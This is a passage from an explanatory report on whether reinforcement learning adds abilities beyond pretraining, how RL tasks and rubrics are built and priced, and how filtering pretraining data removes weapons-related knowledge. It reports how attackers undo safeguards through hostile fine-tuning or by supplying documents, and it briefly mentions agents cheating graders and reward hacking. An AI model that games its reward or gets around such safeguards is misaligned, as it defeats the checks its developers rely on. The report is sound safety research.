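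In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. RL improved the first attempt on these but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. It also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, where the base model almost always failed. Practising problems that were far too easy or far too hard helped much less on these longer problems.

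Differences in the problems tested reconcile many of the earlier results. Yue and colleagues tested RL on school and competition mathematics, which web text covers heavily, so RL had little room to add new abilities. Yuan and colleagues used problems just beyond what their model could do.

A second experiment changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, but kept the underlying arithmetic the same. When none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data came from the new setting, RL on problems from that setting failed to make the model good at them. When simple examples from the setting made up 1% of the data, RL succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. RL therefore needed a few simple examples to build on. The 1% threshold applies to a tiny model that knew nothing except these problems, and a large model might need much less.

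How examples are organised can matter as much as how many there are. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two models on data with about the same proportion of reducing steps, but in one model's data the steps more often followed one another in chains. Only that model learned shortcuts reliably in RL. The other had not seen enough examples of a sustained procedure.

Developers can teach a model missing skills between pretraining and RL, in a stage called mid-training. Zhang and colleagues got 10.8% better results on the hardest problems when they split a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and RL than when they used it all for RL. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes choosing mid-training data to teach the skills that RL will later need, rather than to get the best test scores before RL begins. Both treat text prediction as the way to add missing skills and RL as the way to combine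 them.

### Learning from problems the model never solves

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that ordinary RL gets no signal on the problems that most require new reasoning. One way around this is to mix in easier versions of the task. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that this let a model learn a task where it had no successes and several standard methods failed.

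Partial credit can also help. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model was trained on programming problems it had never solved. It was first rewarded for each test its program passed, then only for passing all of them. For about 450 steps after the switch, it fully solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate jumped to nearly 100%. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), detailed feedback raised the frequency of a chosen behaviour in a small Qwen model from about 0.5% to nearly 50%, while a plain success-or-failure reward did not work.

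These results weaken the claim that pass@k sets a firm limit on RL. RL got past that limit because the model could use the tests and detailed feedback to identify promising partial attempts, so part of what it learned came from whoever designed the reward. Such feedback is much easier to provide for a program with 20 tests than for an unsolved scientific problem.

### What pass@k misses

With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score 64% with 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand. Among grade-school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 out of 25 had at least one correct chain of reasoning. On the AIME, five out of six did, with one further case unclear. Programs that pass a set of tests are hard to write by luck, and programming showed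 the same crossover. Guessing therefore probably doesn't explain the main result, although the hand checks covered few problems.

Pass@k is also based only on final answers, so it doesn't reveal changes in how a model solves problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, examined the structure of solutions to Countdown. After RL, models could combine calculations in arrangements they had not seen in training, though some arrangements remained difficult.

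The distinction between reliability and ability becomes less useful as tasks get longer. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The model would finish about once in 1.4 billion attempts. If RL raises its reliability to 99% per step, it finishes 13% of the time. RL has taught the model no new steps, but the model can now do a task that was out of reach in practice. Real agents can often notice and correct mistakes, so the effect is usually smaller.

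Tests on agents provide stronger evidence that RL creates new abilities. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) varies both the number of attempts and the number of times an agent can use its tools. On tasks that required combining information from several searches, the RL-trained agent's lead grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Most of the improvement was in how the agent used what it found, rather than what it searched for.

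*KARL* (2026) describes search agents trained from the open-weight model GLM 4.5 Air. After three rounds of RL, the agent did better with two attempts than the starting model did with 16. It also solved some training questions that the starting model had failed 16 times. However, 16 attempts are too few to show whether RL created new abilities, because in Verma's runs the RL-trained model was also ahead at 16 attempts but behind at 64.

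### Do the mathematical discoveries of 2026 settle it?

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its general-purpose reasoning models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that the model worked autonomously and used a surprising construction that experts had missed. OpenAI followed with ten more results in mathematics and theoretical computer science on 1 August, according to the references in *OEIS Open* (2026).

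These results show that a model can go beyond what people have written, but not that RL was responsible, because new theorems can also come from combining known ideas. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a survey of AI in science, describes the Erdős solution as involving unexpected connections with elementary geometry, which suggests that the model combined known ideas. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) lists other ingredients besides RL in current mathematical systems, including groups of agents that check one another, outside programs such as Lean, and large amounts of compute used while solving a problem. To isolate RL's contribution, a developer would have to give the base model the same tools and a comparable number of attempts. No developer has published such a comparison for these discoveries.

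AI proofs also differ from human ones in more ordinary mathematics. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), language models re-proved all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, citing only what Euclid's system allowed. The earlier results cited by different AI runs overlapped nearly twice as much as those cited by AI and human proofs. The models evidently hadn't just copied Euclid, but this difference too could come from pretraining, RL or both.

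Some mathematicians expect recombination to have limits. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that more search explores a given kind of mathematical object more thoroughly but doesn't produce a new kind. In August, its author knew of no case where scaled-up search alone had produced one, but called the claim a bet that could prove wrong. Even if the claim is right, much important mathematics may not need new kinds of object.

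### How far the extension could go

The evidence best supports the view that RL recombines and extends what pretraining supplies, but it doesn't show how far RL can extend it. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeatedly choosing problems at the edge of what the model can do. As the model improves, it can begin to solve problems that were previously hopeless, and the developer can train on those next. In principle, many rounds of this could take a model a long way from its starting point, even though each round would look like a modest extension.

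No published experiment has followed that process long enough to find a limit. The controlled studies used small models, artificial tasks and a tiny fraction of the RL compute that a frontier laboratory uses. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, better pretraining made further RL more productive. This suggests that the starting point still matters as RL grows, but these experiments also used small models.

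The environment makes the limits of RL harder to predict. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that a reward creates new abilities only when combined with something that changes what the model can reach, such as search, interaction or new information. Agents that run experiments or read documents get new information, so results from models that only answer mathematics questions could underestimate what RL can add.

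## Do people still supply the tasks and the rewards?

As far as outsiders can tell, people still design most of the environments that frontier agents train in and decide how to score the results. In Absolute Zero, the model could set its own tasks because Python checked every answer. Most paid work has no such automatic check, so someone has to define a good result.

### Rewards when no program knows the answer

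Experts can write the standard down in advance as a *rubric*, a list of things that a good piece of work must do. Suppose a lawyer sets a task that asks for a memo on whether a tenant can end a lease early. The rubric might require the memo to find the right clause, state the notice period, work out the penalty and warn about a deadline. The simplest score is:

rubric reward = criteria met ÷ total criteria

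A memo that gets everything right except the penalty earns 0.75. A language model often does the marking, so the lawyer writes the rubric once and the model applies it to every attempt. In January, people still wrote most rubrics, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a SemiAnalysis report by Kourabi and Patel (2026). (Dylan Patel, and not the Patel who interviewed Sutton, co-wrote the report.) A few companies were trying to get models to write rubrics.

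Experts often can't list everything they care about until they see a draft. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), 30 people each did 20 writing or visual design tasks with an agent. A model drafted a rubric and revised it after each round of edits and comments, and the person could correct it. These rubrics caught 16.0% to 22.3% more failures than rubrics that models or people wrote alone. On a small scale, this resembles Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, in which a user's feedback changes the reward. The model saved people some writing, but it still needed their feedback.

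A developer can also drop the rubric and let a model judge the work by its own standards. The model learned those standards from human text and preferences, so people still supply the reward indirectly. Users' reactions, such as whether they accept a suggestion or rewrite it, are another source of reward.

Measured outcomes come closest to the grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton want. In a simulated sales system, a program can check whether the agent changed the right customer record. Live websites rarely offer such a check. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2026) that a website can appear to accept a form without showing whether the agent filled in each field correctly.

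### The human-written parts of an office task

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain asked 18 people at AI laboratories and at startups that sell environments for their views. In one of their example tasks, the agent has to make a spreadsheet pivot table (a summary that groups rows and adds them up) showing revenue by region.

Software engineers build the environment, a working copy of a spreadsheet program. Someone fills a sheet with sales records, writes the instruction and makes the correct table. Someone also writes a grader, a short program that compares the agent's table with the correct one. If the records show $120,000 of revenue in the north and the agent counts a $10,000 order twice, its total of $130,000 doesn't match and the agent gets no reward.

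People make five parts of this task: the program, the records, the instruction, the reference table and the grader. The agent supplies only its attempts. Models can help write any of the five, especially the code, but one lab researcher told Barber and Denain that sellers often produce buggy, useless copies of websites this way. Careful builders also have a second person solve the task without seeing the answer, to confirm that it can be done. They then look for ways an agent could cheat. For example, a grader that compares only the totals would reward an agent that typed the numbers in by hand and never made a pivot table.

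For specialised work, contractors from the field do much of the task writing. Kourabi and Patel describe finance professionals, doctors and lawyers who design tasks, write the expected solutions, specify the reward and sometimes grade the model's attempts.

Automated pipelines for creating programming tasks still reuse material that people wrote for other purposes. One public pipeline, SWE-rebench, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. A language model wrote the installation instructions for each project. The pipeline then kept a task only if at least one test failed before the programmer's fix and every failing test passed after it. This left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the total. Programmers had supplied the problem description, the solution and the tests for each one. Another pipeline, SWE-smith, uses models and simple programs to put new bugs into working code, which yields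 many more tasks from the same human-written code and tests.

### What developers pay

Barber and Denain report that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complicated product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. A single copy may support hundreds of tasks. A developer that bought a $20,000 copy and 200 tasks at $1,000 each would spend ten times as much on the tasks as on the copy. One seller estimates that training on a task costs about another $2,400 in computing, so a bad task can waste more money than the developer paid for it.

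Total spending is harder to establish. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and forecasts that laboratories' spending will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic spent $90 million a year and that grew fivefold, it would reach $450 million, less than half of the sum the company reportedly discussed.

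The best figures are for Mercor, a company that hires experts to train and test models. Financial documents seen by The Information show gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of that reporting. At that rate, contractors earned about $400 million in six months. These figures cover all of Mercor's work, including grading answers and testing models, so they don't show how much developers spend on environments alone.

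Hourly pay for training models has risen far above the rates for simple labelling. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes advertisements offering attorneys $400 an hour. In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive, Foody, claims a network of more than five million experts in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). Mercor also bought Deeptune, a startup that had built copies of hundreds of business applications for agents to practise on. According to Palazzolo's *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, investors valued Fleet, which also sells such copies, at $750 million in April.

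Chinese developers also buy from American data firms. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with these firms, again with no separate figure for environments.

Some evidence points the other way. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a leaked forecast in which OpenAI's spending on training data falls from $500 million to $200 million a year. The forecast may predate the boom in environments, and a company can spend less on licensed text while buying more tasks. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, also reports that developers now test whether purchased data improves their models and blacklist sellers of messy data.

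### From writing text to writing tasks

Spending on human work for AI training is growing, and the work itself is changing. 虎嗅网 reports that data companies once sold mainly labels for pictures and text, and that developers now want tasks, environments and ways to check results. Developers also buy recordings of people at work. A recording of someone using an application sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete workplace task for about 10,000 yuan.

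Demand persists partly because tasks stop being useful as models improve. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task it always fails. Once the success rate reaches about 70%, a developer may discard the task and look for a harder one. Fewer people can write these harder replacements, which may be one reason for the $400 hourly rate. Models could eventually write the replacements themselves, as they already can for short Python programs.

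The tasks people write contain far less text than a pretraining corpus. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion buys a million tasks. If each came with 2,000 words of instructions, documents and grading criteria, they would total 2 billion words, while a large corpus holds tens of trillions of tokens. People could read all the tasks before training, which they can't do with the corpus, so dangerous ones would be easier to find and leave out.

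Spending on environments is also an imperfect sign of learning by trial and error, because developers use some environments to collect successful attempts for the model to imitate. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories behind the frontier tend to prefer this approach. Karpathy, who invested in a company that hosts environments, made a similar distinction in 2025, saying he was "bullish on environments" but "bearish on reinforcement learning specifically", according to Dataconomy.

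### Learning from consequences without a reward

*Early Experience*, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues first released in October 2025, lets an agent learn from the results of its actions even when nothing scores them. The method starts from expert demonstrations, which record the right action at each step of a task. At every step, the model proposes several alternatives, tries them in the environment and records the results.

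The model learns from these records in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, it learns to predict the result of an action, such as the error message that follows an invalid date on a flight-booking site. It then trains on the expert's actions as usual. In *self-reflection*, the model compares the results of its own action and the expert's, and explains why the expert's action was better. If a shopper has a budget of $20 and the model picks a $30 red shirt instead of the expert's $15 blue one, the explanation is that the red shirt costs too much. The model then learns to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

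Both methods use the same next-token loss as pretraining. World modelling partly addresses Sutton's complaint that a language model learns what a person would say instead of what will happen, because the text the model predicts is the environment's response.

World modelling and self-reflection both beat plain imitation of the experts in every combination of eight environments and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, world modelling raised success at online shopping from 47.3% to 58.6%, and self-reflection raised success at travel planning from 17.2% to 32.2%. On a harder set of web tasks, success rose from 4.9% to only 8.5%.

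The methods reduced the need for human data without removing it. In the shopping environment, models trained with these methods on an eighth of the demonstrations beat models trained by imitation on the full set. Zhang and colleagues then applied GRPO in three environments that could supply rewards. Models that had first trained with early experience performed better after GRPO than those that had first trained only by imitation. GRPO applied directly to the raw model did worst and was unstable.

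Self-reflection also depends on the expert being right. The model has to explain why the expert's action was better, even when the alternative would have worked too. Zhang and colleagues found that adding many alternatives brought diminishing returns, partly for this reason. An agent trained this way could meet the expert's standard more reliably, but it is hard to see how it would exceed that standard. World modelling isn't limited by the expert's standard, but the agent learns only what will happen, and something else has to determine which outcomes are good.

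### A coding assistant that learns from corrections

In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) start from the same problem, that in open settings no automatic judge can determine whether an agent did what the user wanted. They treat the user's finished work as the right answer, and they tested this approach in CodeBuddy, a coding tool in daily use at Tencent Cloud.

CodeBuddy suggests code at the cursor. Suppose it suggests a line that multiplies price by quantity, and the programmer adds a discount. Echo records the code before and after the suggestion, waits until the programmer moves elsewhere, and uses whatever code is now in between as the training target. A second model trims this to the part the programmer needed at that moment, and a filter removes faulty code and passwords. CodeBuddy's model then learns to predict the corrected line from the surrounding code.

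Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, it was 25.0% with the earlier model and 37.6% with Echo. A tool can raise its acceptance rate by withholding low-confidence suggestions, but the tool's share of all code at Tencent Cloud also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%.

The five-month rise doesn't show a model improving by itself as experience accumulates, because the engineers were refining how they extracted, cleaned and mixed the data throughout that time. The main training set also stayed fixed at 50,000 examples, less than 2% of the roughly 2.7 million requests the tool received each day. A separate test on Python provides better evidence that more experience helps, since increasing the data from 30,000 to 200,000 examples generally improved the predictions.

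Echo also relies on human writing, because it trains the model to imitate lines that programmers wrote, corrected or approved. This gives developers access to human work that never reaches the public web, which is valuable if useful public text is running short. Dong and colleagues speculate that such data could make pretraining less central, but their own model went through long pretraining, including an extra 500 billion tokens of code, and it only completes short passages.

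### Slow, ambiguous and misleading feedback

Programmers finish a line of code within minutes, but most real-world consequences take longer to appear. R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps. If each step required eight weeks to measure whether advice had improved people's fitness, the run would last 1,600 years. Developers could start new batches before the old results came in, but the model would then be learning from the behaviour of much older versions of itself.

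Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which action led to the result. Dong and colleagues say that Echo works over minutes or hours, but that when a project takes weeks, it is unclear which suggestion contributed to the final code. GRPO is also hard to use with real users because it needs several attempts from the same starting point. A developer can reset a copy of a spreadsheet 16 times, but can't return a customer to the situation they were in before they received bad advice.

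Quick feedback can still measure the wrong thing. A programmer may leave a temporary fix in place to meet a deadline, and Echo would treat it as the correct answer. A badly designed program can pass its unit tests. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, after finding substantial problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it checked. Training on tasks like these would penalize an agent for good work or reward it for bad work.

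### Which work do agents already learn from experience?

Developers don't publish how much of each skill comes from which stage of training, so the divisions in this table are partly a judgement.

| Kind of work | Source of the reward | How agents mainly learn it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Board games and simple video games | Rules and scores | Experience, in systems built for games |
| Competition mathematics, formal proof and programming with tests | Known answers, proof checkers and unit tests | Human text first, then experience for much of the later improvement |
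| Web research and office software | Simulated applications, reference answers and rubrics | Human text and demonstrations, with a fast-growing part for experience |
| Legal, medical and creative work | Experts' rubrics, model judges and users' reactions | Human text and human judgement |
| Work whose results take months, such as managing a chronic illness | Little that training can use so far | Human text |

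Only games are learned mainly from experience in the strict sense, where people supply just the rules and the score. The boundary between the other groups moves whenever someone builds a good environment, and most occupations still lack one. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that public tests for agents cover 208 of 923 American occupations, including 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Developers' private environments may cover more. The map also counts 5 of 7 legal occupations as covered, although few legal questions have answers a program can check. Expert-written standards can therefore evidently extend testing, and perhaps training, well beyond mathematics and code.

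## What do safety measures on the training corpus achieve, and what do they assume?

Agents still learn most kinds of work mainly from text, so developers can limit what an agent knows by changing its corpus. They can add documents, such as examples of good conduct, or remove documents on a dangerous subject. In published experiments, removing documents has eliminated much of the targeted knowledge with little loss of other abilities. But the models in those experiments were small, and none went through large-scale RL.

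### How filtering works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, by preventing them from acquiring knowledge related to biological weapons in the first place. Developers can instead train a finished model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but attackers can usually undo this within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of text). O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that experts designed as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

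The filter has two stages. In the first, a program searched the whole corpus for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in the corpus without further checks. This search takes very little compute, and it leaves only about 8% of documents for the slower second stage.

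In the second stage, a small neural network, which O'Brien and colleagues had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, scored each flagged document between 0 and 1. This classifier might pass a hospital leaflet that mentions pathogens but would remove a paper on altering viruses. The cut-off was about 0.01, so it removed even documents with low scores. In the last phase of training, the keyword stage flagged 9.4% of documents, and the classifier cleared almost half of those.

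The researchers then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models given filtered text trained on some of it twice to reach that total. A developer can't apply this method to a finished model, which has already learned from the unwanted documents.

Building and running the filter took 0.83% of the compute used to train one model. About half of that went to generating data with a larger model, which has to be done only once. Running the classifier over the flagged documents took about 0.25%.

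### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a stricter filter that removed every document the keyword stage flagged. Random guessing would score 25% on both versions of WMDP-Bio.

| Test | No filter | Both stages | Keywords only |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.3% | 35.4% |
| WMDP-Bio, without seeing the options together | 36.3% | 25.7% | 24.4% |
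| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.4% | 55.5% |

The filtered models still beat guessing on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because they had learned test-taking tricks. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. The researchers had already dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may have remained. In the other version, where the model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models scored about the same as guessing. This is better evidence that the knowledge was missing.

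Filtering did little harm to general ability. With both stages, the average score rose slightly, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 44.9% to 43.9%. The keyword-only filter did slightly more harm because it also removed harmless documents that contained the listed terms.

### Resistance to hostile fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining. Those safeguards also failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models that had them on unrelated Wikipedia text, whereas the filtered models' scores didn't change. Further training therefore doesn't seem to restore the filtered knowledge unless it covers the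 subject.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that the attack's 10,000 steps are not many. It took about 17 hours on two processors, and its 305 million tokens were less than 0.1% of what the models had trained on. The researchers expect a shortage of good text to hinder attackers more than a shortage of computing power. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous text would be harder to produce.

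The filtered models lacked the information, but they could still use it when it was given to them. To test this, the researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the filtered models could read the relevant abstract, they answered well, as the unfiltered model did.

Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal processing of harmful text, did prevent this. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up a document doesn't need a model to repeat it. That is reassuring for single questions, but less so for an agent that can combine many documents over a long task.

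Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Models trained on text without toxic or harmful content have sometimes been easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise facts from a few documents but can develop a tendency such as rudeness without any precise knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

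### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared pairs of models trained from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one with the weapons-related text and one without. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They describe this as a 33% reduction, because it removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model had beaten guessing. On multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removed about 43% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing.

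The filtered model was not significantly worse than the unfiltered one at general knowledge, code or prose, though the results for mathematics were noisy. The unfiltered model knew little about weapons to begin with, so the experiment is weak evidence about frontier models. Chen and colleagues left testing the filtered model's resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

Chen and colleagues' choice of classifier shows how hard it is to judge a filter in advance. In a preliminary test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, was slightly better at spotting harmful documents than a much smaller model trained on labelled examples. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it only to recheck what the small model had flagged. The model trained on the resulting corpus did slightly *better* on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. They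 suspect the preliminary test was misleading because its documents were written by language models and differed from real web pages.

Another proposal is to filter out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or hack its reward. This might make a base model less inclined to do either, but reward hacking would be hard to prevent this way, because a flawed reward can reinforce it during RL whatever the corpus contained.

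### Finer filters and active suppression

Harmful and harmless material often appear in the same document, so removing whole documents wastes useful text and can still miss short dangerous passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of OpenAI's early model GPT-2, which learned some basic French from a few phrases scattered through English web pages. They propose filtering individual tokens rather than whole documents. In their strictest version, a classifier replaces each unwanted token with a placeholder, and the model is never trained to predict it.

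The experiments used medicine as a safe substitute for dangerous subjects, with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one-thirtieth after filtering whole documents. Both methods worked better on larger models. Token filtering also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions, probably because the model only had to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones.

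Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning results are less favourable to document filtering than those in *Deep Ignorance*. They compared filtering with *unlearning*, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Restoring the largest model's ability to predict medical text took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The two studies are hard to compare, because *Deep Ignorance* tested a narrower subject and measured how well models answered questions rather than how well they predicted text.

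Developers can also train against the unwanted knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical text from the corpus, then interrupted normal pretraining with steps that raised the model's loss on medical text. To restore a billion-parameter model's normal prediction of medical papers, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as after filtering alone.

Filtering is much less durable in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning can reverse the filtering at relatively low cost. All the sequences came from public sources, so an attacker wouldn't face the shortage of data that O'Brien and colleagues expect.

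### What developers report about their own filtering

Rathi and Radford say most frontier laboratories use basic data filtering as a safety measure. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that no frontier developer had explained exactly what it removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked. OpenAI made the clearest statement that year, saying it had filtered an open-weight model's training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) mentions "safety filtering" but doesn't say which topics it covered.

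The 2026 documents are no more specific. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes text "curated and filtered for quality and safety". It lists keyword rules and classifiers among the tools for removing illegal content, but doesn't mention weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's better conduct partly to changes in the composition of its pretraining data, but gives no details.

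Anthropic's September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions only "deduplication and classification" of training data. The protections it lists against chemical and biological misuse include classifiers that monitor conversations, security against model theft, and a bug bounty, but not corpus filtering. Anthropic may filter weapons-related text without listing it. It also has a reason to prefer controls on use, because it can lift them for approved users, whereas a filtered model would lack the knowledge those users need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could still serve trusted users by giving their models access to a separate database of sensitive information.

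Beam, an open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, combines filtering with large-scale RL. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining used 23.8 trillion tokens, and four weeks of RL then generated more than 100 million attempts. The company says it filtered the corpus for harmful content, but the only categories it names are duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar material. It leaves filters for individual harms to future models.

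Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models. The test's makers report that 31% is above the median score of experts answering questions in their own specialities. The finished model knew a great deal about this subject, whatever Reflection AI had filtered out of its training data, though the test can't show how much of that knowledge came from RL. The top five models scored within one percentage point of each other. Reflection AI rates the added risk from releasing Beam as limited, partly because comparable open models already exist. Filtering one open model's training data therefore does little to reduce overall risk if people can download an equally capable unfiltered model.

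### Four assumptions behind filtering

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that governments could use filtering to suppress information. It claims that a model can't generate information missing from pretraining unless later training or the user's context supplies it. This strong claim leaves out the possibility that the model could work the information out. Filtering depends on four assumptions, and a different claim about learning from experience could undermine each one.

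| What filtering assumes | The claim that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge enters the model through the corpus | Agents can start with no human data |
| Developers can inspect the corpus before training | Humans no longer supply the tasks and rewards |
| Nothing later puts the knowledge back | RL takes a growing share of training compute |
| The model cannot work the knowledge out | New abilities come mostly from RL |

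*Knowledge enters through the corpus.* The agent Silver hopes to build at Ineffable Intelligence would have no corpus to filter, so developers would have to limit what it could observe and do. No such agent exists yet, so for now this is the most likely of the four assumptions to hold. But agents that start from text also read web pages and program output during RL, so the corpus is no longer their only source of knowledge.

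*Developers can inspect the corpus before training.* Inspection can miss things even in a fixed corpus, as it did with the French phrases in GPT-2's data, and nobody could have read Beam's 100 million attempts in advance. Developers can still check tasks that people write. If models wrote the tasks too, as in Absolute Zero, developers would have to screen both tasks and attempts during training. A filter could discard an attempt before the model learned from it, but the filter would have to keep working as the model's behaviour changed with every update.

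*Filtering assumes that later training won't restore the knowledge.* O'Brien and colleagues tested this with far less further training than frontier developers now do after pretraining, so filtered knowledge has many more opportunities to return in a frontier model. But the training task matters more than the amount of compute. The Wikipedia test suggests that a long run of RL on spreadsheets might restore nothing, while a short run in which an agent searched biology papers could restore a lot.

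Filtering assumes that the model cannot work out the removed knowledge for itself. AlphaGo Zero could rediscover professionals' standard corner sequences because the rules of Go determine which moves work, so deleting those sequences from a collection of human games would not have stopped it from learning them. But a model reasoning from textbooks may never arrive at a surprising laboratory result without doing the experiment. Filtering should therefore be more reliable for facts that someone had to measure than for methods that follow from general principles.

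Whether RL can rebuild a filtered skill also depends on what the filter leaves in the corpus. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiments with small models, RL failed in settings that pretraining had barely covered. If large models behave similarly, a filter that missed a few documents could still prevent RL from rebuilding the skill. But a frontier model can also draw on related subjects that those small models never saw.

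### When earlier models write the corpus

The distinction between corpus and experience is also becoming less clear. OpenAI says it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic used synthetic data from other models for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with RL, so text they write can contain what they learned by trial and error. If one of them discovered a better way to find bugs and wrote thousands of worked examples of it, the next model could learn the method by predicting text, without repeating the trial and error.

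Turning experience into documents could help with filtering, because developers can search the documents before training. But developers would have to filter model output as well as web pages, because an older model trained on unfiltered text could write the removed knowledge back into the corpus.

Synthetic documents may also be harder to judge than web pages. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false documents about biological threats to the corpus, hoping to make their filtered models even less knowledgeable. A language model wrote the documents by altering real scientific text. Training on them often raised the filtered models' scores on the biological-threat tests instead. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. So a document that contains no correct dangerous information can still raise a model's score on a test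 of dangerous knowledge.

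## Can experience bring back knowledge that was filtered out?

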